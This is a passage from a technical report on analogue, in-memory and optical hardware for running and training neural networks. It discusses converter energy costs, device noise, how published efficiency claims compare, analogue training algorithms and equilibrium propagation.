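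| Flash memory | Trapped charge controls how much current a transistor passes | Writing is slow and wears out the cell |
| Static memory (SRAM) with capacitors | Digital bits decide which capacitors add their charge to the column | Each weight needs several cells |
| Gain cell | Charge on a small capacitor controls a transistor's current | The charge leaks away |

Precision and capacity vary widely. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) cites resistive cells with 2,048 distinct levels (11 bits). Commercial designs use fewer levels. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the MLX300, a resistive-memory chip TetraMem has just sent for manufacture, holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights. A language model with 7 billion weights would need about 110 of these chips. A chip too small for the whole model has to keep loading weights from outside, which brings back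 the data movement that computing in memory is meant to avoid.

Optical chips do the same sum with light. An input sets the brightness of a beam, a modulator lets through a fraction that represents the weight, and a detector adds up the light from many beams. Neurophos, a start-up in Austin, plans a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 modulators running at 56 billion steps per second. Its chief executive told The Register that standard silicon modulators, at about 2 millimetres long, are too large to compete with digital chips (Jacobs, *Startup claims light-based chip could deliver 10x Nvidia's performance at similar power*). Neurophos says its own are about 10,000 times smaller.

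### Converters and the price of each bit

Most of the chip is digital, so an analogue-to-digital converter has to convert the 5-microampere current in the example into a number. Digital-to-analogue converters turn digital inputs into voltages. In a well-known design called ISAAC, the circuits around the arrays use about half of the energy, and the analogue-to-digital converters are the largest consumer, according to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors*. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025) found that analogue-to-digital converters use up to 60 percent of the energy in leading chips.

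Taller columns need fewer conversions per multiplication. If one conversion takes 2 picojoules, it adds 1 picojoule per multiplication in a two-row column, which cancels the energy saving. In a 512-row column, it adds only 0.004 picojoules.

Taller columns are also harder to read accurately. The range of possible sums grows in proportion to the number of rows, but the typical sum grows only with the square root of that number, because positive and negative products mostly cancel. For a 512-row column with random 4-bit inputs and weights, about 95 percent of the sums fall in the middle thirtieth of the range. A 9-bit converter that covers the whole range has 512 output values but would rarely use more than about 17 of them.

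Chen, Stouraiti and Verma (2026), of Princeton University and the analogue chip company EnCharge AI, simulated this problem on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, in *SMART-AIMC*. Their design uses 9-bit converters for most columns and 12-bit converters for the most sensitive ones. It splits 8-bit numbers into 4-bit halves, so each multiplication takes four passes. The table shows the number of conversions needed for one output of a layer with 4,096 inputs. On an 8-bit digital chip, Llama 2 has a perplexity of 5.47.

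| Rows per column | Conversions per output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 5.73 |
| 256 | 64 | 6.07 |
| 512 | 32 | 7.01 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 12.06 |
| 2,048 | 8 | 344 |

Precision has a similarly sharp limit. With 512 rows, replacing the 9-bit converters with 8-bit ones raised perplexity from 7.0 to 310.

Extra bits of precision in a converter take much more energy because of thermal noise. One more bit halves the voltage step the converter must resolve, so the noise voltage must halve too. That requires four times the capacitance, which takes four times the energy to charge. Once noise is the limit, three more bits multiply the converter's energy by 64. At low precision, other uses of energy dominate, and the total rises more slowly with each added bit.

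For this reason, an efficiency figure means little unless the precision is also given. The usual unit is TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second for each watt, with a multiplication and an addition counted as two operations. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) describes an array that reaches 1,023 TOPS/W with 1-bit inputs, 2-bit weights and 1-bit outputs, but 8.4 TOPS/W with 7-bit inputs, 4-bit weights and 7-bit outputs.

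Placing the converter's steps better can recover some precision without adding bits. A sum of products of zeros and ones is always a whole number, so Kavishwar and Shanbhag line up the steps with the most likely whole numbers instead of spacing them for a smooth range of voltages. In a simulated column with 256 rows, this needed 3 fewer bits than earlier methods and was still more accurate. The method depends on a clear gap between neighbouring sums, so it works less well when the circuit is noisy.

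### Noise, drift and uneven devices

The array adds its own errors before the converter reads the output. Halving both voltages in the two-row example would cut the energy to a quarter, but it would also halve the current and bring it closer to the noise. Momeni and colleagues note that lowering the power of a physical network generally brings its signals closer to the noise.

Manufacturing differences add fixed errors. If the 20-microsiemens resistor is really 18, the column delivers 4.6 microamperes instead of 5. The wires also have resistance, so cells far from the source receive less than the intended voltage. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) lists these two effects as the main limits on such a chip. A manufacturer can measure fixed errors and correct for them, but drift undoes the correction over time. Gain cells drift especially fast. In *Analog In-Memory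 Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (2024), the stored charge decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so about a tenth of it is gone after half a millisecond.

Capacitors avoid much of this trouble because chip factories can make them very precisely. Chen and colleagues consider analogue noise largely solved in capacitor-based designs, which leaves conversion as the bottleneck.

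### The digital parts that remain

Suppose a computer uses 100 joules on a task, 50 of them for multiplying by weights. Making those multiplications completely free leaves 50 joules, so the total only halves. In general, if a share f of the energy becomes s times smaller, the whole system improves by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

If multiplication takes a fraction f of the energy, making it more efficient can reduce total energy use by at most a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 10 when f is 90 percent and 20 when f is 95 percent.

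Chen and colleagues modelled a chip that shows the effect in a language model. It multiplies by the weights in analogue arrays and computes attention, normalisation and the activation functions in digital circuits. Attention suits analogue arrays poorly because it multiplies activations by one another, and activations change with every text. The table gives the energy one layer of Llama 2 uses to process 2,048 tokens, calculated from Chen and colleagues' efficiency figures for their most accurate setting, which has a perplexity of 5.57.

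| | All digital (mJ) | Weights in analogue (mJ) | Weights free (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by weights | 343 | 49 | 0 |
| Everything else | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Total | 398 | 104 | 55 |

Analogue arrays make the weight multiplications 7 times as energy-efficient, but the whole layer only 3.8 times as efficient. This is because the 8 percent of operations still done digitally use more than half of the layer's energy. If the arrays used no energy, the layer would be 7.2 times as efficient.

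Designers are therefore trying to move more of the work into analogue circuits. *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro* (2025) describes a chip whose converters apply the activation function while they measure the current. On the very small task of recognising 12 spoken keywords, it reached 92 percent accuracy, and the system was 2.2 times as efficient as earlier designs.

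### Sorting the energy claims

Published savings range from about 4 to 10,000 times, largely because they cover different things. Some cover only the multiplication, some were measured on a whole chip, and others are projected for a chip or system that nobody has built.

| System | Precision | TOPS/W | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital multiplier, 28 nm | 8-bit | 5 | Multiplication alone |
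| Analogue array, 28 nm | Equivalent to 8-bit | 128 | Multiplication alone, measured |
| Lightmatter optical processor | 16-bit | 0.8 | Whole processor, as reported |
| EnCharge EN100 | – | 24 | Whole product, company target |
| TetraMem MLX300 | 4-bit | 50–80 | Chip, company target |
| Design by Chen and colleagues | 8-bit | 17–23 | Weight multiplications and their memory traffic, modelled |
| Neurophos Tulkas T100 | 4-bit | 235–470 | Whole chip, projected |

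The 28-nanometre array's efficiency advantage shrinks when more of the system is counted. By itself, the array is 26 times as efficient as the digital multiplier, according to *IMC-CLINIC* (2026). Chen and colleagues base part of their model on measurements of an array by the same team. When they include memory traffic and the converters that a language model needs, the advantage is 7 to 10 times, and for a whole layer it is about 4 times. They also compare against a simple digital chip made with the same, older manufacturing process, not the best digital chip on the market.

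*Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues, 2025) describes Lightmatter's optical processor, a rare case with figures for a complete machine. Good News Network reports that it performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. That is 0.8 TOPS/W, about the same as the advertised peak of an A100, which came out in 2020. This is impressive for a new technology, but it saves no energy compared with the A100. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* explains that the company now concentrates on connecting chips with light.

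#### A thousand times less power

In-memory computing could cut power consumption by a factor of 1,000, according to *Tackling the AI energy problem* (Simon, 2026), a radio piece on research by Cornell, IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. For a whole computer to achieve this, everything except the multiplication would have to use less than a thousandth of the present total, but in the model above it uses 14 percent. A factor of 1,000 is conceivable for low-precision multiplication alone, but no measurement here comes near it for a complete system.

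#### A hundred times better than a GPU

Mythic, which computes in flash memory, talks of efficiency up to 100 times that of GPUs. Its chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, told Harold (2026) in an interview, *Mythic and Videantis*, that matrix multiplication is 95 percent of the problem. If that is also its share of the energy, eliminating that energy entirely would make the chip 20 times as efficient. To reach 100, the other 5 percent would have to become at least five times as efficient. Mythic has chosen the digital chip designer Videantis to handle that part. The interview includes no measurements of the combined system.

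#### Ten thousand times less energy for attention

The largest figure comes from the gain-cell design, which computes attention in two arrays. The first passes its results to the second as pulses, without converting them to digital numbers. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) reports that this uses up to four orders of magnitude less energy than GPUs, but the saving applies only to attention. In the all-digital layer above, eliminating the energy used by attention and all other non-weight operations would reduce the total by just 14 percent. The design would help much more in a chip that already multiplies by weights in analogue arrays, or with very long texts, because attention uses a larger share of the energy in those cases.

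Flash.gr's *Κίνα* reports that a Peking University chip improved energy efficiency by a factor of more than 200, but on matrix factorisation, a method for recommending films and compressing images. The chip does the hardest step of that algorithm in one go. The result doesn't apply to neural networks, which use energy differently.

#### Digital chips are also improving

Analogue chips have to beat current digital chips, which also benefit from low precision. A digital multiplier's circuitry grows with the square of the number of significant digits, so shorter numbers need much less of it, and Nvidia's recent GPUs can calculate with 4-bit numbers. Neurophos projects ten times the speed of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs at similar power, which implies that Rubin already reaches roughly 24 to 47 TOPS/W at 4 bits. The EN100's target is at the bottom of that range, and the MLX300's is at most about three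 times higher. These are peak figures for very different products, but they suggest a much smaller analogue lead than comparisons with older digital chips do.

### Products that only run trained models

Mythic's flash-based processors are built to run networks already trained on digital hardware. Mythic's *Accelerate AI Innovation Today* advertises them for cars, robots, defence and company language models, and says customers have deployed the technology. EnCharge's EN100, which fits a laptop's small M.2 slot, is also built to run trained networks. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, gives its target as 200 trillion operations per second on 8.25 watts. TetraMem plans to run audio, vision and small language models.

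Neurophos is further from the market and does not expect to ship chips before 2028, and then only thousands at first. The chips are meant for the stage in which a language model reads its prompt, and their projected speed is 470 quadrillion operations per second on 1 to 2 kilowatts. One grid of the size and speed described above would provide only about a quarter of that speed. Optics does not solve the converter problem, because the light itself takes little power and most of the energy goes into converting between light and electricity.

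Running a trained model suits analogue hardware because the weights stay fixed, so the manufacturer can correct each chip's errors once for years of use. Training changes the weights constantly, which puts much greater demands on the memory cells. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) suggests using analogue chips for running models and perhaps for limited fine-tuning, and conventional chips for full pretraining.

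### Replacing converters with random bits

*Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm*, by Jaiswal, Datta and Makin at Purdue University, describes an attempt to train without precise converters. With backpropagation, an analogue chip would have to convert the stored activations into digital numbers. The Purdue method adapts the channel-wise version of Forward-Forward so that each unit outputs only 0 or 1, and a larger input makes a 1 more likely. The next layer then adds up the weights of the units that output 1, with no multiplication.

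The proposed hardware for such a unit is a p-bit, a device with an unstable magnet that flips at random. It turns an analogue input voltage into a binary output voltage, so it works like a noisy 1-bit converter that uses very little energy.

One random bit carries little information about the size of the input, so the researchers use several p-bits with the same weights, give each a higher threshold than the last, and count how many output 1. With seven p-bits and an input of 2, the average count is 2.1, close to the 2 that a ReLU would give. The table shows test accuracy in percent for a version that also uses the random bits instead of the activation function's slope when updating the weights.

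| P-bits per unit | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8 | 77.5 | 53.5 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 88.4 | 68.8 |
| 7 | 99.3 | 89.5 | 72.4 |
| 7, losses computed before batch normalisation | 98.9 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

With seven p-bits, the method roughly matches ordinary channel-wise Forward-Forward, but both remain 10 to 20 points behind backpropagation on CIFAR-10. In hardware, batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over many examples, brings back ordinary multiplications and large memory reads. Leaving it out of the local losses, as in the last row, avoids many of these operations but lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by 8 points.

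The researchers estimate that the seven-p-bit version would use about a tenth of the baseline's energy if memory access dominates, and between a tenth and a hundredth if arithmetic does. They calculated this by counting operations and ran the experiments in software on GPUs, so the saving has not been measured on p-bit hardware. The baseline assumes 32-bit numbers, but training commonly uses 16 bits, which would halve the memory saving. The estimate also covers only a single batch, and the binary networks trained for about twice as many epochs, which would halve the saving again. Together, these corrections would reduce a tenfold saving to about 2.5-fold. The estimate assumes digital arithmetic, and an analogue version might save more if engineers could find a substitute for batch normalisation that works without reading everything out to memory.

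## Training on analogue memory chips

Training changes a network's weights thousands of times, mostly by tiny amounts. On a chip that only runs a model, the manufacturer can read back and correct every write, but during training this would take too much time and energy. Memory cells used for training therefore have to change their conductance in small, equal and repeatable steps. Real cells do this badly, and most research on analogue training tries to get good results despite this. Simulated analogue chips can now train a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2, though not as well as digital chips can. The largest networks trained on real devices have about 200,000 weights.

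### Backpropagation on a crossbar

A single crossbar can do the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. In the forward pass, the chip applies the activations to the rows as voltages and reads the currents from the columns. In the backward pass, it applies the errors to the columns and reads the rows. In the worked example, the weights from units A and B to the output were 0.6 and 0.8, and the output error was −1. Applying −1 to the output's column gives −0.6 on A's row and −0.8 on B's, which are the error shares that backpropagation needs. Both passes use the same devices, which avoids the weight transport problem, but the chip needs converters on both edges of the grid.

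Short voltage pulses update the weights, each moving a device's conductance up or down by one step. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu et al., 2025) describes a scheme in which pulses travel along the rows and columns, and a device changes only where two of them coincide. Suppose each row fires at random at a rate proportional to its activation, and each column at a rate proportional to its error. Over 20 time slots, A's row might fire 10 times, B's row 5 times (its activation is half as large) and the output's column 10 times. On average, A's device then gets 5 coincidences and B's gets 2.5, matching the 2:1 ratio of their gradients. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, and this scheme updates them all at once with 8,192 streams of pulses.

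Digital circuits still handle attention, normalisation and the activation functions. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) also calculates the weight gradients digitally, because the contributions of different examples largely cancel. If one example contributes +10.0 and another −9.9, the total is only 0.1, and a small rounding error in either number can exceed it. In the paper's digital test on a small Transformer, 8-bit weights or activations did almost no harm, but 8-bit gradients badly damaged training.

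In one design, a digital buffer adds up the updates for each weight, and the chip fires a pulse only when the total reaches a full step. This keeps the gradient accurate but limits the energy saving, because the weight gradients are still computed digitally. They take 2 of backpropagation's 6 FLOP per weight, so even if the other 4 used no energy, the arithmetic would be at most three times as efficient. The chip also has to fetch and rewrite one buffer entry per weight at every update.

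### Small steps and unequal steps

A device with 256 levels (8 bits) that covers weights from −1 to 1 has steps of about 0.008. An update of 0.0001 is about 1/78 of a step, so the chip must either add up about 78 such updates before applying a pulse or apply a pulse at random for about one update in 78. Li and colleagues report that training in memory typically needs at least 8 bits to match digital results.

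A device with many levels can still have inaccurate write steps. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) describes a molecular device with 14-bit resolution, or about 16,000 levels, whose write steps vary by 8.9 percent. Random variation like this causes limited error because it averages out. Over 100 pulses in the same direction, the total change would be off by only about 0.9 percent.

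The error from asymmetry accumulates during training. If an up pulse adds 1.0 to a weight and a down pulse removes 0.8, ten pulses in each direction raise the weight by 2 instead of leaving it unchanged. Training constantly produces opposing pulses, because even at the best possible weights some examples push a weight up and others push it down.

The step size usually also depends on the device's conductance. Up steps shrink as the conductance approaches its maximum, and down steps shrink as it approaches its minimum. The two are equal at an intermediate conductance called the symmetric point. Down steps are larger above that point and up steps are larger below it, so opposing pulses pull the weight towards it.

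Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements*, calculate where the weight ends up. For a simple device whose step sizes change linearly, training in effect minimises

loss + (Σ / 2τ) × w²

instead of the loss alone. Here w is the weight measured from the symmetric point, τ is the largest weight the device can hold, and Σ is the average size of the noise in the gradient. For example, let the loss be ½(w − 0.5)² and τ be 1. With Σ = 0.2, the weight settles at 0.42 instead of 0.5, and with Σ = 1 it settles at 0.25. Training for longer doesn't remove this error, but less noisy gradients reduce it.

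### From Tiki-Taka to Residual Learning

Gokmen and Haensch proposed the best-known remedy in *Algorithm for Training Neural Networks on Resistive Device Arrays* (2019). They called it Tiki-Taka because it continually passes information between two parts of the system. The gradient pulses go to an auxiliary array, and the chip regularly reads that array and transfers what has accumulated there to the main array.

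Engineers subtract a reference value from each auxiliary device so that its symmetric point counts as zero. When the main weights are nearly right, the gradients average out and the auxiliary weights should be near zero, which is where the asymmetry pulls them. The main array is still asymmetric, but this matters less because the transfers shrink as training converges. In simulations, Gokmen and Haensch could not distinguish the results from those of ideal devices.

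The method depends on accurate reference values. *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (2026) notes that the symmetric point differs from device to device, so engineers have to measure it and calibrate each device before training. Rasch, Carta and colleagues addressed this in *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training* (2024). Their methods build on Tiki-Taka and regularly flip the sign of the gradients entering the auxiliary array, then flip it back at readout. If a reference value is off by 0.1, the error adds 0.1 to the reading in one period and subtracts 0.1 in the next, so it largely cancels.

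The theory came later, in 2024, when Wu and colleagues proved in *Towards Exact Gradient-Based Training on Analog In-Memory Computing* that Tiki-Taka can reach an exact solution where plain analogue training cannot. Their proof covered only one special kind of linear device. The 2025 paper, by researchers at Cornell, IBM and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), shows how much this restriction matters. In its simulations, Tiki-Taka became worse than plain analogue training when the symmetric point moved from 10 to 30 percent of the way to the device's maximum.

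That paper generalises the idea as Residual Learning. During training, the network computes with

main weight + γ × auxiliary weight

where γ is a fixed number, and the auxiliary array learns the correction that the main array still needs. Suppose the best weight is 0.5, the main weight is 0.3 and γ is 0.4. The right auxiliary weight is then 0.5, since 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. When transfers have raised the main weight to 0.4, the right auxiliary weight is 0.25, and it reaches zero when the main weight is correct. Tiki-Taka corresponds to γ = 0, where the auxiliary array collects gradients but doesn't affect the network's output.

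Wu, Xiao and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/√K over K updates, the same rate as ordinary digital SGD, with no error left over. The proof assumes that every auxiliary symmetric point is exactly zero and that weights stay away from the limits of their range. It also assumes that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, which is not true of neural networks, though the researchers expect they can relax this condition.

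A second version, v2, smooths the noisy readings in a digital buffer and transfers an update only when it amounts to a full step. The table shows test accuracy in percent after fine-tuning pretrained image networks on CIFAR-100.

| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital SGD | 81.12 | 83.98 |
| Plain analogue SGD | 68.98 | 79.88 |
| Tiki-Taka / basic Residual Learning | 76.17 | 80.80 |
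| Tiki-Taka v2 | 78.56 | 82.82 |
| Residual Learning v2 | 79.83 | 83.90 |

Residual Learning v2 nearly closes the gap here, but Tiki-Taka v2 does slightly better on the easier CIFAR-10. All these results come from IBM's simulation toolkit, with the symmetric points set exactly to zero as the proof requires. Real devices would need calibration first, and any remaining error would bring back some of the drift. Li and colleagues extend the method to devices with few levels by adding more arrays, each learning the error left by the earlier ones.

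### Networks on real devices

*Making Analog Training Scale* surveys on-chip training studies and lists the largest network from each study that put every layer's weights on analogue arrays. The table shows a selection of these networks.

| Year | Analogue weights | Task | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16 | Two-class digit recognition | Real devices |
| 2020 | 2,800 | MNIST | Real devices |
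| 2015 | 165,000 | MNIST | Real devices |
| 2020 | 199,000 | MNIST | Real devices |
| 2018 | 205,000 | CIFAR-100 | Real devices |
| 2025 | 26.6 million | CIFAR-100, fine-tuning on 2 or 5 classes | Simulation |
| 2020 | 34.0 million | CIFAR-100 | Simulation |
| 2026 | 123.5 million | Web text | Simulation |

The largest network trained on real devices dates from 2018, so almost all growth since then has been in simulation. Ambrogio and colleagues trained it and described its accuracy as equivalent to that of ordinary training. The network was probably a classifier that used image features from a digital network, since its 205,000 weights are about the number needed to connect 2,048 features to 100 classes. If so, only the last and easiest part of the learning took place on the analogue array.

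Physical experiments also commonly rely on a host computer or laboratory instruments, which may calculate the gradients, route the signals or control the pulses. Measuring the array's energy use would therefore not give the energy use of a complete training machine. The survey found no hardware that integrates the backward pass and update circuits in a way that could scale up. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical neural hardware, likewise distinguishes learning in small arrays from large-scale work that only runs trained models.

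The largest simulation, by Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, is the best evidence that analogue training could work for language models. They trained Transformers with 6.8 million to 123.6 million parameters from scratch, the largest on 2.4 billion tokens, using a device model based on measurements of electrochemical memory cells. Loss scaled as the number of parameters to the power −0.231, compared with −0.238 for digital training, so the ratio of analogue to digital loss grows by only about 1.6 percent for every tenfold increase in parameters.

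However, the gap between analogue and digital training is still large. In a comparison at three smaller scales, the biggest analogue model reached a loss of 4.87 and its digital counterpart 4.55. The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues implies that digital training could match the analogue result with about a quarter of the computation. An earlier analogue method ended at a loss of 10.8, which is no better than guessing. Most of the improvement came from matching the signals to the converters' range and choosing better starting weights.

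The simulation used 16-bit converters for inputs and 9-bit converters for outputs, but didn't model their energy use. As the previous section explained, each extra bit can add substantially to that energy use, so the energy saved by analogue computation would have to exceed what the converters and the additional training consume. The researchers present the result as evidence of feasibility, not of better efficiency, and they ran each main experiment only once.

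### Wear and write energy

Reading a resistive memory cell does little damage, but repeated writing wears it out. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* gives an endurance of roughly a million to a billion write cycles.

Whether this endurance is enough depends on how often the chip writes to each cell. Training the smallest GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens takes about 20,000 updates if each one covers half a million tokens. At one pulse per weight per update, even the weakest cells would last for 50 runs, but at 30 pulses they would last for only one. If the chip sent coincident pulses after every token and each weight received a pulse one time in ten, a single run would take a billion pulses per weight, the upper end of the range. These figures are rough because a small pulse may cause less wear than a full switching cycle. With Tiki-Taka, the auxiliary array would wear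 out first because it receives most of the pulses.

Large batches also spread the energy of each write over many tokens. In the earlier crossbar example, a multiplication and addition took 0.0045 picojoules, so reading a weight forwards and backwards for one token takes 0.009 picojoules. Over half a million tokens, those reads take 4,500 picojoules, so a single write to the weight would have to use that much energy to double the array's energy use. If the chip wrote after every token, a write of only 0.009 picojoules would double it.

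But large batches require something to add up the gradients. At its advertised peak, an A100 uses about 1.3 picojoules per FLOP, so adding them up digitally takes about 2.6 picojoules per weight and token, nearly 300 times as much as the two analogue reads, not counting their converters. Designers therefore have to choose between frequent analogue writes, which wear out the cells and add noise, and digital gradients, which limit how much energy the crossbar can save.

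### Training digitally and copying the weights

Most developers avoid the problem by training on digital hardware and copying the finished weights to the analogue chip. The copy is inexact because errors in writing the weights add to the device variation and drift described earlier. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* notes that the network may later need recalibration or retraining.

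Noise-aware training, also called hardware-aware training, prepares the network for these errors. In each forward pass, the program adds random errors to the weights and rounds the signals as the chip's converters would. Backpropagation then tends to produce weights that still work when slightly wrong. Training stays digital, so it costs at least as much as before, and only running the model becomes cheaper. The method can still be worthwhile, because running a widely used model can account for more than 90 percent of its total energy use and cost, according to the same review.

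Real analogue chips can achieve good accuracy, and IBM Research reports 92.81 percent on CIFAR-10 for a phase-change memory chip built to run trained networks. If the physical chip runs the forward pass during training, as in the compromise that Momeni and colleagues describe, the weights adapt to that chip's fixed faults, such as a column that always reads too low.

Repeating a large language model's whole training run with simulated noise would take a great deal of compute, so researchers look for ways to adapt a finished model with less. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) trains only small LoRA adapters, which improved results on simulated hardware. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) avoids retraining. In its simulations of phase-change and resistive memory one day after the weights were written,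 unmodified language models mostly did little better than chance. The paper's corrections raised accuracy by 28.1 points on average. With 6-bit or 8-bit converters, two corrected models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters came within 4 points of their digital accuracy, but models with 1 to 2 billion parameters had larger gaps.

### Solving for the update in one step

Analogue circuits can also speed up one part of digital training without holding the network's weights. Ordinary gradient descent looks only at the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use its curvature, which describes how the slope changes as the weights move, and can therefore take better steps. Suppose two weights have gradients of 5 and 10, and the curvature matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The second-order step (x, y) is the solution of

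2x + y = 5
x + 3y = 10

which is x = 1 and y = 3. If the loss is exactly quadratic, subtracting these values from the weights reaches the minimum in one update, which plain gradient descent cannot do here because it moves the weights in the ratio 5 to 10.

On a digital chip, the work of solving such equations grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. An analogue solver stores the matrix in a crossbar and feeds in −5 and −10 as input currents. Amplifiers adjust all the column voltages at once until the currents on each row cancel, which happens when the voltages equal the solution, 1 and 3.

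The main weakness has been low precision. *RePAST* (2022) estimated that second-order training needs matrix inversion accurate to at least 16 bits, while existing circuits managed 8. In October 2025, Sun Zhong's group at Peking University reported reducing the error from about one part in a hundred to one part in ten million. Solvers can reach high precision by repeatedly correcting their solutions. If each analogue solution is off by 5 percent, calculating the remaining error and solving again for the correction reduces the error to 0.25 percent. Six rounds bring it below one part in ten million, provided the system calculates the remaining error accurately each time.

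According to the South China Morning Post, the team behind this research said the device could be 1,000 times as fast as top digital processors "with future improvements". TMTPost's *Chinese Researchers Achieve High-Precision, Scalable Analog Computing Chip Rivaling Digital Accuracy* (2025) gives a range of 100 to 1,000 times for tasks such as separating radio signals from many antennas, but neither figure is for training a neural network.

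Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested training separately in *First Demonstration of Second-order Training of Deep Neural Networks*, using a resistive-memory solver to train a two-layer network to recognise handwritten letters. Training took 26 percent fewer epochs than with SGD with momentum and 61 percent fewer than with Adam. These figures imply that Adam took almost twice as many epochs as SGD, so Adam may have been a weak baseline. On a larger task, the group reports 5.9 times the throughput and 6.9 times the energy efficiency of leading digital processors.

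#### The AX100

The Chinese company Anatrix has turned the Peking University research into a product, the AX100 chip, which completed a first manufacturing run in October 2026. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* reports that the company considers it the first of its kind to solve matrix equations in a single step. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported in November that each solution takes less than 100 nanoseconds at about 80 milliwatts, which works out to at most about 8 billionths of a joule.

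In training tests, the second-order method used with the chip reduced the resources needed for weight updates by 92 percent on an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input) with 2.93 million parameters. The reduction was only 56 percent on a Transformer, the type of network used for language models, with 2.72 million parameters. The smallest GPT-2 has about 45 times as many parameters as that Transformer.

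The newspaper doesn't say which digital method or chip Anatrix compared it with, or whether "cost" means energy, time or number of operations. The saving applies only to updates. If updates used a quarter of the energy of a training run, for example, a 56 percent saving would reduce the total by 14 percent.

The published figures also leave out the time needed to write the matrix into the chip. If a 512-by-512 array took one 100-nanosecond pulse per row, writing it would take 51 microseconds, over 500 times as long as one solution, and accurate writing usually needs several pulses. Solving many equations with the same matrix reduces the writing time per equation, but curvature changes during training, so the chip must rewrite the matrix from time to time. The matrices must also stay small. A complete curvature matrix for the 2.72-million-parameter Transformer would have over 7 trillion entries,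 so practical methods approximate it with separate, much smaller matrices for each layer. The newspaper gives no maximum matrix size for the AX100, and the only size it mentions for the chip's tests is 128 by 128, for radio signals.

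## Physical systems that compute their own learning signal

Training on a crossbar still leaves much of the work to digital circuits. Some physical systems can do more of it themselves, because their response to a small push at the output shows how each part should change.

The best-developed method of this kind is equilibrium propagation. In simulations it performs almost as well as backpropagation on photographs, but the devices that have learned this way are very small. Other methods get the learning signal from light travelling backwards, from a digital model of the device, or from trial and error. They differ mainly in how much an engineer has to know about the hardware.

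### Equilibrium propagation in a small circuit

Many physical systems settle by themselves into a state of minimum energy, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. In a network of resistors connected to fixed voltages, the voltages settle where the resistors together dissipate the least power. Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, showed how to use settling both to compute an answer and to learn from its error:

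1. In the free phase, hold the inputs fixed, let the system settle and record its state.
2. In the nudged phase, push the output weakly towards the target and let the system settle again.
3. Change each parameter according to the difference between the two states at that parameter's own location.

Suppose three resistors form a chain from a 3-volt source to ground, each with a conductance of 1 siemens. The point between the first two resistors acts as a hidden unit and settles at 2 volts. The point between the last two is the output, which settles at 1 volt. If the target output is 2 volts, the loss (half the squared error) is 0.5.

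To nudge the output, the experimenter connects it to a 2-volt source through an extra resistor with a small conductance β. With β = 0.1, the output rises to 1.063 volts and the hidden point to 2.031 volts. The gradient for each resistor's conductance is then approximately

(nudged voltage² − free voltage²) / 2β

where both voltages are measured across that resistor.

| Resistor | Free voltage | Nudged voltage | Estimated gradient | Exact gradient |
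|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source to hidden point | 1 | 0.969 | −0.308 | −0.333 |
| Hidden point to output | 1 | 0.969 | −0.308 | −0.333 |
| Output to ground | 1 | 1.063 | 0.645 | 0.667 |

The first resistor isn't directly connected to the output, but the voltage across it in the two states is enough to estimate its gradient. Subtracting half of each estimated gradient from the corresponding conductance raises the output from 1 to 1.38 volts and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.19.

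### Why the difference gives the gradient

In general, a system has an energy E that depends on its state and on its adjustable parameters θ. The nudge adds a small multiple of the cost C, so the system minimises F = E + βC. Scellier and Bengio's result is

dC/dθ = limit as β → 0 of [∂F/∂θ in the nudged state − ∂F/∂θ in the free state] / β

This holds because the system settles at a minimum of the total energy F, where small shifts in the state don't change F to first order. The settled energy therefore changes with β at the rate C, and with θ at the rate ∂F/∂θ. Differentiating by β and then θ gives the same result as the reverse order. The rate at which C changes with θ, which is the gradient, therefore equals the rate at which ∂F/∂θ changes with β, which the two phases measure.

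For resistors, E is half the sum of each conductance times the square of the voltage across it. The derivative of E with respect to one conductance is half the squared voltage across that resistor, which gives the rule in the table.

### Conditions on the nudge, the connections and the settling

The formula is exact only for an infinitely small nudge. In the example, β = 0.1 gives −0.308 instead of −0.333, and β = 0.01 gives −0.331. But a smaller nudge amplifies the effect of measurement errors. If one voltage reading is off by a millivolt, the estimate shifts by about 0.01 when β is 0.1, and by about 0.1, almost a third of the gradient, when β is 0.01.

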